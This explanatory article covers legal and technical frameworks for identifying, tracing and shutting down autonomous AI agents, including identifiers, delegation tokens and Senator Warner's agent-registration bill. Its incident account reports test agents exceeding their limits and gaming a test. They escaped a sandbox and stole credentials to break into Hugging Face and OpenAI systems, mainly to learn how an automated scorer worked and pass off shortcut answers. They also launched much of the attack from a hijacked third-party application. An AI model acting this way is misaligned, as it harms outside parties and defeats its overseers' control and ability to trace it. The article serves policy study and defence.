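# Identifying, tracing and shutting down autonomous AI agents: the legal frameworks

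## What autonomous AI agents are and why the law struggles to stop them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things. An autonomous agent can act for hours, days or longer without a person directing each step. Because it can do harm while nobody is watching, lawmakers and scholars have proposed that every agent be identifiable, that its acts be traceable to whoever set it running, and that someone have clear legal authority to switch it off. The need for such rules became concrete in July 2026, when agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. About a week passed before either company knew whose agents they were.

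### From goal to action

A language model by itself only turns input text into output text. In an agent, the software around the model acts on that output. Suppose a person asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The software gives the model this goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a payment card. The model outputs a request to use one of them, for instance to search an airline's site. The software carries out the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again to get the next request. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done, the agent reaches a limit on time or money, or someone intervenes. Engineers call running the model "inference", and an agent stops acting when inference stops.

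According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), agents differ from chatbots because they act directly on the world, for example by using a flight-booking site, and from traditional software because they can adapt to instructions that leave out many details. The user therefore sets the goal but not the steps the agent takes to reach it, and those steps can be unexpected.

Any one agent involves several parties. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and produced its weights, the file of numbers that makes it up. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and gives it its task. The host is the cloud company or data centre whose computers it runs on. The agent also acts on services run by others, such as an airline, a bank or a social network. One company may fill several of these roles, or unrelated parties in different countries may fill one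 each.

None of these parties necessarily sees everything the agent is doing. The airline sees requests from an internet address, and the host sees a customer account and busy processors. The developer can read the model's inputs and outputs if it serves the model from its own machines, but sees nothing if the deployer has downloaded the weights and runs them elsewhere. The deployer knows the agent's goal but may have stopped monitoring the agent.

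Someone harmed by an agent needs to know which agent it was, who is responsible for it, and who has the authority to stop it. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* breaks this problem into more specific questions, including on whose behalf an agent acts, how long its permission lasts, and whether anyone can revoke it. The internet's existing checks don't answer these questions, because they mostly establish that a user or device is genuine.

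### Zittrain's warning

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described the problem early on, in a July 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*. The Berkman Klein Center's *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (2024), a notice of the essay with the same title, quotes his concern about AI that "doesn't simply talk with us, but also acts out in the world". He explained his reasoning at greater length that October in Zittrain, Frazier and Patja's podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024).

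Zittrain describes agency as varying along three scales: how far a system works out its own steps from a general goal, how far it acts outside the chat window, and how long it keeps going unattended. The last, which he calls "set-it-and-forget-it", poses the greatest problem for the law. Most online services require regular payments, which make customers decide again whether to continue and leave a trail back to them. An agent can run without either check. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, much as people reserve a domain name for ten years, and leave the agent running. Zittrain's example is a person who puts $500 into an agent with orders to make somebody's life miserable online wherever that person's name appears. The agent may carry on after the grudge has faded, and whoever started it "might be long gone".

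He proposed two technical remedies. The first borrows from internet routing, where each packet of data carries a counter of its remaining hops and routers discard the packet when the counter reaches zero. An agent could likewise halt after a set number of steps until a human restarts it. The second is a label that marks traffic as coming from an agent and provides a way to reach the person behind the agent. He compared this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without identifying the driver to every passer-by. The law could encourage people to use the labels by capping the liability of those who do.

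In 2024 Zittrain could not point to a stranded agent of this kind. His precedents were older and simpler programs, chiefly the Morris worm of 1988, which its author released onto the early internet and which spread much further than he expected. Zittrain had better support for his observation that nobody kept an inventory of where models were running or who had set them up. Two years later the lack of an inventory mattered even though the deployer was one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

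### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. For 198 of them, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, two models took part in the incident that followed. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran both with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no open route to the internet.

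The trouble began earlier, in training, when an agent that lacked a file left a written request for it on 12 May in a store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Heavy agent traffic knocked the store out on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it knew of and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

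By the next day agents had rebuilt the message board and found another way onto the internet. On 10 July one agent collected 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face login credentials and posted them for the others. Hugging Face runs a site where developers share models and datasets, and according to the agents' reasoning logs, they inferred that it might hold material about the test. Between 11 and 13 July they combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and download four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) excerpts a timeline of about 17,600 separate actions that Hugging Face later recovered, spread over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Hugging Face says the only customer content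 the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with this test and a related one.

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' transcripts. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They also disputed OpenAI and Hugging Face's first explanation, that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers by a shortcut, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that the company's own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached its answer. The break-in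 gained the agents nothing, and in both accounts, no person had asked for it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, drove the intruder out and reported it to law enforcement, but could not identify the intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. It said it did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether that model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download. The intruder was hard to identify partly because the agents, which ran on OpenAI's machines, had taken over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched much of the attack from there.

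On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, which at first seemed unrelated. Investigators traced it to an outside storage account that the agents had used, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files there. They told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and that its investigation had also found the same storage account and an OpenAI hostname. Both companies had been investigating the same event. They established this by comparing private records rather than from a label on the agents' traffic, and the comparison happened because OpenAI, which had deployed the agents, came forward with what it had found.

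Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. Hugging Face's defences had ended the activity only on its own machines. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July OpenAI halted the active test runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages, and blocked the test from running. By 23 July it reported having shut down every workload that used the research model's family, and it had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the model and on others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had missed. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and host, with the legal right to act and good reason to hurry, but it still needed nine days to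 find and shut down the last known copy.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, calling it unprecedented and confirming that its models were responsible. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In its fuller reports of 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. It described the episode as a "warning shot" and estimated that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running then. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm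 is false. As Forlini observed, OpenAI did not publish the agents' prompt, so outsiders still cannot compare what the agents did with what OpenAI told them to do.

### An object in law

Existing law treats an AI system as an object that people make, own and use. It has no legal standing of its own, so it cannot own money, be sued, commit a crime or be bound by a court order. An order to stop must therefore go to a person or a company, and a victim claiming damages must trace the harm to someone whose act or neglect caused it. This works well enough for most objects, because the person responsible is nearby or has left a name on the object. An agent can be hard to trace to anyone, and even a victim who manages it may find that the legal tests for liability fit the case badly.

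The difficulty is clearest in criminal law. The security technologist Bruce Schneier asked in Schneier on Security why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the case differed from that of the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the laboratory. Robert Morris was convicted under that act, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter other people's computers without permission, but not that he meant to do damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI set its agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, and the published record does not show anyone telling them to enter Hugging Face. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said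 the offence requires "that you knowingly hack a website". The agents' logs do contain text acknowledging that the access was probably unauthorised, but the agents are objects, so that text does not itself establish what any person knew. A prosecutor would have to build the case on what OpenAI's staff knew after May.

Negligence looks more promising because it depends only on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and the decision in June to let the test continue after an alert is the usual kind of evidence for that. But the field is so new that courts have little to measure reasonable care against. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a policy report from Georgetown University, lists points likely to cause dispute, including the use of industry standards to judge negligence, agents' "state of mind", their legal personhood and the rules on principals and agents.

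Those last rules can cause confusion because of the shared word "agent". In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and owes the principal duties such as loyalty. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, uses this body of law to analyse AI agents. Principals keep human agents in line by rewarding them well, monitoring them and penalising misconduct. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with systems whose decisions nobody can interpret and which work at great speed and scale. The July incident supports this argument. The agents broke in while pursuing the reward that OpenAI had set, a passed test, and the monitoring raised its decisive alarm six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

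Regulation aimed at companies also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, as was the case with the model mainly responsible for the breach. In the first weeks Hugging Face only made an informal request. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for publication of the details and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Formal responses came later, in bills that would let governments order a developer to shut a system down and in a lawsuit that California filed in November, which Smalley (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

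### Four situations

How much this helps depends on who can be found and who controls the computers. Four situations need separate treatment, and a victim may not know at first which one they face. For several days, Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was a rogue commercial system or an anonymous person using a downloaded model.

The easiest case is a hosted agent with a known deployer, because there is someone to sue and someone to command. The open questions are whether anyone outside the company may order a halt and how fast the company can comply. The July incident fit this case once the two companies had compared their records. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, the policy writer Dean W. Ball stresses how much it mattered that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's hardware. The agents reached out across the internet, but if all else had failed, somebody could have cut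 the power to the machines.

A hosted agent may instead have a hidden deployer, who is responsible for it and perhaps even watching it, but whom the victim cannot identify. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* recounts a small case in which an agent published angry attacks on a person. Someone claiming to be its operator came forward voluntarily, but only after six days, and said that they had never told it to write such things. The instructions they produced did not look hostile, but their claim to be the operator was unverified. In such a case, the host or the developer may well hold an account name and payment details, so the problem is getting access to those records.

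Good records may not be enough if the deployer can't be reached. The person may have died, the company may have dissolved, or the name on the account may be untraceable, while prepaid computing keeps the agent running, as Zittrain foresaw. The host can still end inference, but it may hesitate to cut off a paid-up customer on a stranger's complaint. The law then has to establish who may order the shutdown and who bears the losses if that order turns out to be wrong.

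Copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, are the hardest case. Shutting down one copy leaves the others running, and the developer has no way to turn them off. Ball expects agents that would also earn money, pay for their own computing and spread their weights across many hosts, so that shutting down any one host would not stop them. He considers this inevitable, and says he has met well-funded people who intend to release such agents. The incident that prompted his essay is weak evidence about when this will happen, since by his own account those agents made no attempt to copy their weights or find other computers. Ball also points out that every copy of a large model needs a great deal of computing, which someone has to supply and someone has to pay for. The host therefore remains a point of control even where the developer and deployer are out of reach.

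Open weights also helped to contain the damage in July. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A rule broad enough to remove such models from circulation would also have taken that tool from the defenders.

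## How an agent identifier works

An agent identifier is a code or credential that distinguishes one agent from others. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare private records to learn whose agents had carried out the July attack. With identifiers, a service could in principle learn whose agent it is dealing with from the agent itself, at first contact. How much the service learns depends on what the identifier is attached to.

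### Model, product or running copy

A shop could use a model identifier to learn how capable the model behind a visiting agent is and which faults testers have found in it. But thousands of agents may run on the same model. If a customer's shopping agent and a fraudster's agent both did, the shop could not tell them apart or block one without blocking the other.

An identifier for a product, such as one company's assistant, at least leads to a company that can receive complaints. Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI training, already use roughly this kind of identifier. OpenAI's crawler uses the name GPTBot, and site owners can ask any program using that name to stay away. But the name does not distinguish one user's activity from another's, and any program can copy it.

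*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for identifying each instance, meaning one running copy with one user and one history of interaction. Two copies of the same product can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned. If each copy has its own identifier, a service can block the faulty one and report it to the company that runs it, while the rest carry on. The proposed identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, so it also keeps the information about the model. In the July attack, the system part would have pointed to OpenAI's research model, and the instance part would have separated the agents that joined in from those that did not.

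Users can pause, copy and combine agents, so it can be hard to tell where one running copy ends and another begins. Chan and colleagues would issue a new number when a user opens a new chat and keep the old number when the user reloads a saved one. If a conversation splits in two, each branch would get its own number with a link to the original. A user could still escape a bad record by pasting the old conversation into a new chat. The company running the agent might detect this by comparing the user's inputs, but Chan and colleagues would reserve such an invasive check for high-stakes uses.

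### What the identifier records

An ID number is of little use unless it links to other information. Chan and colleagues list the agent's past behaviour, its properties, its context (such as its standing instructions) and its relations to other agents as information it could link to. For a first trial, they suggest only a link to the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a link to a database of incidents involving that system, and the ID numbers of any agents that started this one or that it started. They think the user's identity may belong in the ID only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure.

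Connecting an agent to a legal person is a separate step, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls identity binding. Someone first confirms who the person or company is, then links that identity to the agent or to its actions. Banks already do the first part when they check a new customer's documents, but many online services know their users only by a pseudonym. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it under set conditions, much as internet providers disclose a subscriber's details in a criminal investigation. The agent could also be linked to someone other than its user, such as a manager who reviews its work or an insurer that has agreed to cover its mistakes.

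A service may want information about an agent as well as who is responsible for it. A user, a company or an outside auditor can certify the agent by making a signed claim about it, such as which tools it can use, how much a human supervises it, or whether it deletes confidential data afterwards. Some of these claims are hard to check. To certify that nobody has hijacked an agent, an auditor might have to read its whole history, including its user's private information, and the certificate would become less reliable the longer the agent ran.

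Certifiers can also be careless. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, often did not carry out the checks it advertised. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a 2009 finding that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because the seal attracted the sites that most needed to look trustworthy. A law that relied on certificates for agents would therefore also need someone to inspect the certifiers.

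### Keys and signatures

Anyone can copy a number, so these schemes rely on digital signatures. Signing software creates a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who asks. To sign a message, the software uses the private key and the exact text to compute another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if even one character has been changed. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

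A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text. It does not show who the holder is, so a trusted third party has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular person or company, as certificate authorities do for websites. A valid signature also does not show that the text is true. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. An ID that linked to that card would have given outdated information even if its signature was valid.

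A thief could also copy a genuine signed ID and attach it to a different agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and other companies, describes a defence in which the agent's software signs each request with the agent's own private key. A copied ID doesn't contain that key, so the thief cannot sign new requests.

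### A purchase of up to $200

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a person can pass limited authority to an agent. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used protocols that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar service read their flight details from an airline.

Suppose Ruth wants an agent to buy her a printer for no more than $200. She first signs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that can confirm to others who she is. The provider issues a signed ID token, a small file with information about her. She then registers the agent with the provider, though the company supplying the agent could do this in the background. The agent gets its own token, which holds its identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.

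Next, Ruth's software creates a delegation token and signs it with her private key. This token permits the agent to buy a printer for up to $200. It contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can use it for a different person or agent. It also gives an expiry time and a web address where a shop can check whether Ruth has withdrawn her permission.

The agent finds a printer for $180, and the software around the model presents the tokens to the shop. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because hostile text on a web page could cause it to reveal them. The shop's computer checks Ruth's signature and confirms with the identity provider that the tokens for Ruth and the agent are valid. It checks that the price is within the limit and that the expiry time has not passed, then consults the web address to see whether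 the permission is still in force. If any check fails, the shop refuses the sale.

If the checks succeed, the shop takes the payment and logs the sale. Kasselman and colleagues propose that every such log should include the agent, the user, the action requested, the decision, the time and a transaction number, in a form that reveals later tampering. They also recommend that the shop replace the agent's token, for use among its own computers, with one that works only for this transaction. Someone who found the replacement in a log file could not use it to raise the amount or buy something else.

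A single shop can check only its own sale against the limit. If the agent spent $150 there and $150 at another shop, each would see a purchase under the $200 limit. Only a party that sees every payment, such as the card issuer, can enforce a cap on the total. For similar reasons, South and colleagues advise having a booking service store the card and enforce the limit, rather than giving the model a card number and telling it to keep to a budget.

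If Ruth withdraws the permission, any shop that checks the web address will refuse the token, but a shop that skips this check, or relies on an answer it stored earlier, may still accept it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid the use of stored approvals after a notice of withdrawal, and they favour short-lived credentials that need frequent renewal. If a credential lasts an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, even if no notice ever arrives. After revocation, the agent keeps running and can still use any other credentials it has.

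The delegation token could also settle contract disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may be responsible for whatever a reasonable outsider would think the agent was allowed to do. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents, and expect verifiable permissions to reduce the need for it. A shop that has read a signed limit of $200 can hardly argue that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $500, and Ruth would struggle to disown a sale at $180. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 American states, also gives shops a reason to check the token. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught.

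The example is easy because software can compare two prices. If Ruth had asked for "a decent printer from a reputable shop", a conventional program could not have enforced the instruction, and a model might have interpreted it differently than she intended. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate such instructions into precise rules, such as a list of approved shops, and that the user review them before the agent starts. People may miss errors in a long list of rules, and they tend to click yes without reading if the software asks for approval too often.

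The identity provider can also see each service where Ruth's agent signs in. An alternative format, called verifiable credentials, lets the agent show a signed statement directly to the shop and reveal only the facts that the sale requires. This format depends less on a central company, but its tools for renewing and revoking credentials are less mature. South and colleagues expect that combining the two will often be the practical choice.

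### Passing authority to another agent

An agent often hands part of its task to a second agent, which may belong to another organisation. This risks giving the second agent more authority than the user gave the first. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on a description of what its user has allowed. The accounting agent restates the permission precisely, as read-only access to two columns of one set of transactions. The user or the first agent approves this, and the system logs it. An auditor can later see what the user allowed, how the second agent interpreted it and which data that agent opened.

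This arrangement depends on the second organisation enforcing the limit, which the user cannot directly verify. If the first agent gives the approval, no person has looked at the new wording. An agent that moves between organisations also moves between login systems. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent exchange its token for one that the next system accepts, so that each system issues its own permission and nobody passes on the original token.

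### Standards in late 2026

Most of the parts in these designs are years old, but by early December 2026 neither of two leading bodies working on agent identity had finished a standard. One is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues reached its latest version in July, and by September the IETF's working group on the identity of running software, known as WIMSE, had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft.

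The July draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, backed by a credential with an expiry time. The identifier belongs to the running software, a slightly different unit from the instance in *IDs for AI Systems*. The token names the user separately, so one identifier could serve several users in turn, and a service that blocked it might cut off all of them. The draft doesn't specify how software should turn a user's request into a list of permissions.

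Another IETF group works on how programs find agents, such as all the agents in a shop or all those that a company offers its customers. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes managing agents' identities and searching the wider internet, and it would not create a worldwide list of agents.

The other body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency whose guidance many companies follow voluntarily. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and is still accepting feedback, with no closing date,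 through the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE). NIST staff later published two articles, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the American government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

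### Stolen, borrowed and multiplied identities

Anyone who steals a working credential can act under its owner's name, as OpenAI's agents did in July. API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, are the worst credentials for identifying agents because they often stay valid for months and work for anyone who has them. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using them for agents and prefer short-lived credentials tied to a private key, which the owner can keep in a protected chip. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from attackers.

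An attacker can redirect an agent without stealing its credentials by using prompt injection, planting text that a model mistakes for instructions. The shop's checks all succeed because the signature is valid and the permission is current. In that case the limit protects Ruth, since the hijacked agent still cannot spend more than $200 at the shop. An owner can also lend an agent's identity to someone, or use it to buy something for somebody else, much as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues expect the risk to the lender's reputation to discourage lending, but see no easy way to stop such purchases. They also warn that people may accuse an innocent owner of what a thief did, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

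One person may hold many identities even without stealing any. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating numerous fake accounts to play them. Giving each agent a separate identifier doesn't prevent this if he can create as many identifiers as he likes. The remedy is to bind each agent to something scarce. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account, which is convenient but gives little protection, since anyone can open dozens. It is much harder to obtain multiple government identity documents or personhood credentials. A personhood credential shows that a real person is behind an agent without giving that person's name. Binding agents to companies still allows one person to hold several identities, because one person can set up several companies.

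An agent with sound credentials can also start others that have none. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and directs them to make scam calls. If each sub-agent's ID links back to its parent, and the telephone company records the ID with each call, the police can follow the links to the user. They concede that this fails if the user picks AI companies that issue no IDs, or runs the sub-agents on the user's own machines, but suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID. They also think the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time in this case.

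### Agents that present no identifier

Deployers choose whether to give their agents identifiers. Honest deployers often do, because an identifier helps an agent gain access and trust, but someone planning a fraud has good reason not to. A valid credential is therefore some evidence that the deployer is willing to answer for the agent. The lack of one proves little, because the unidentified visitor may be a hobbyist's agent running an open-weight model or an ordinary program that nobody thought to label. An identifier scheme mainly separates agents with cooperative deployers from everything else.

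This is still useful to a service, which can deal with identified agents on normal terms, knowing it can block one of them and complain to someone. If it refuses unidentified agents, a fraudster's agent has to steal or borrow a credential, or pass as a human, before it can move money or make calls. Each of these takes effort, and the owner of a stolen credential can revoke it. Refusal also encourages honest deployers to get credentials. Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way, without a central authority to enforce them, partly because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked them. Let's Encrypt, a free service, made the necessary certificates easy to obtain, and Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for people who run their own agents.

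A service can refuse unidentified agents only if it checks credentials and can recognise an agent. In July the agents reached Hugging Face's servers through unknown flaws and other people's credentials, so a rule against unidentified agents would probably not have kept them out. On ordinary websites, the puzzles meant to tell humans from machines are unreliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes giving agents a separate entrance, with simpler pages and more generous limits to encourage them to use it. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close this entrance and keep the site open to people. Agents will have less reason to use the entrance as they get better at using pages built for humans, which the paper expected to happen soon.

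Refusing all agents without IDs would also shut out people who run their own agents for legitimate purposes, or force them to go through a large company. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests they can make. That would hinder a spam campaign, which depends on volume, but a fraudulent transfer can do damage with a single request. The case for requiring an ID is strongest where one action can do serious harm, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to obtain IDs from agents that make large payments.

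## Registers of agents and the duty to register

Deployers can ignore identifiers unless a law obliges them to use one. A compulsory register creates that obligation. The law states who must register, an official list records the person or company responsible for each entry, and anyone who fails to register faces a penalty or loses access to something. States keep such registers for the objects they launch into orbit and, more familiarly, for cars. Police can trace a car's keeper from its number plate because the keeper had to give a name, and they can stop a car for having no plate without first showing that the driver has done anything else wrong. Similarly, failing to register an agent would itself be a breach, and an authority could act on it without proving fraud.

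*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how heavily existing law relies on official lists of people and firms. A person needs a registered birth or an official identity to use the courts and claim many legal protections, and a company exists only because company law creates it. Agents have no equivalent. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI policy has concentrated on what the rules should be and neglected what is needed to make them work, including registration and identification of autonomous agents.

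### Registration as the price of access

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 29 June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It is mainly a competition measure. Users of a large online platform would have the right to choose an agent to shop, post or change settings there, and the platform would have to provide a separate software interface for that agent. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year. For example, an Amazon customer could use her own agent instead of Amazon's Alexa (Goodman, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, 2026).

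The register is meant to protect users and platforms from some of the agents that this right would let in. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft, gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that harvested Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

The duty to register falls on the "custodial user agent provider", meaning any entity that operates or offers an agent that a user has authorised to act on a large platform. The provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, before any of its agents uses the interface. The register would therefore list providers rather than individual agents. If Ruth, who wanted a printer for under $200, uses a company's shopping agent, only the company must register. If she runs her own agent, the draft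 treats her as a provider, so she must register.

The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, vouching for themselves that they meet the terms. The FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft makes access depend on registration and does not mention a favourable evaluation, so a provider could apparently send its agents onto platforms for up to six months based only on its own attestation. The FTC's rules could prevent this, but the draft does not require them to.

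Certification is optional. The FTC may recognise independent bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the draft's own and periodically check agents against them. A certificate in good standing creates a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning the FTC would assume that the provider had met its duties unless someone produced evidence to overturn that assumption. No certification body may belong to a single provider or platform, or take most of its revenue from one. A body could still get all its revenue from the companies it certifies, so the rule would not by itself prevent carelessness of the kind TRUSTe showed with its privacy seals.

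The duties resemble those of a lawyer or a trustee, and no contract can waive them. An agent must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions, avoid profiting at the user's expense and act with ordinary care. It must keep real-time records of its actions and make them available to the user. It may pass its authority to another organisation's agent only with the user's express permission. Because software cannot owe legal duties, the draft makes the provider responsible for taking reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies, and holds the provider accountable for any pattern of violations.

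Almost all of these duties protect the user and do little for a stranger whom the agent harms. The draft requires the agent to show its records only to the user, who may also tell it to delete them. If the person with a grudge in Zittrain's example ran the agent himself, he would be both its user and its provider. The agent would be following his directions faithfully, and he could have it delete the evidence.

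If a provider or one of its agents breaches the duties, the FTC can deregister the provider. The sanction is blunt because it affects every agent the provider offers, including those that complied with the duties. It also leaves the agents running. The provider loses its right to use the interface, and platforms arguably gain a ground for refusing access to its agents.

A platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or an agent whose user has withdrawn consent. It must also set the security and privacy standards reasonably needed to protect against threats, and file them with the FTC for publication. If it refuses an agent under those standards, it must explain why to the provider and the FTC and allow time to fix the problem. The draft provisionally sets this period at 14 days. The platform can keep the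 agent out in the meantime. The provider may appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it.

The draft puts the duty on the provider and permits, but does not require, platforms to refuse unregistered agents, although the summary from Warner's office states that only registered agents will be able to act on large platforms. An unregistered provider that used the interface would violate the act, and the FTC would treat this like a breach of one of its own consumer-protection rules. When setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so the total could be very large for a company but quite small for someone running one agent alone.

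### Does the bill tie each agent to a person?

According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The June draft contains no such requirement. Its nearest provisions, which concern permission, require the FTC to write rules ensuring that a request made for a user is "a verifiable request", and rules for checking an agent's requests for user data. The draft also requires NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status.

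The FTC could write those rules to require that every agent carry a link to a named person. It could also accept a credential that proves some user gave permission without revealing which user, much as the formats described in the previous section allow. The draft itself puts the deployer on file only when users run their own agents, because those users register as providers. Even then, the draft does not list what a registration must contain.

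Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same scheme of registration before access, optional certification and deregistration in its analysis of the introduced bill, and reports that the bill was pending in that committee. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

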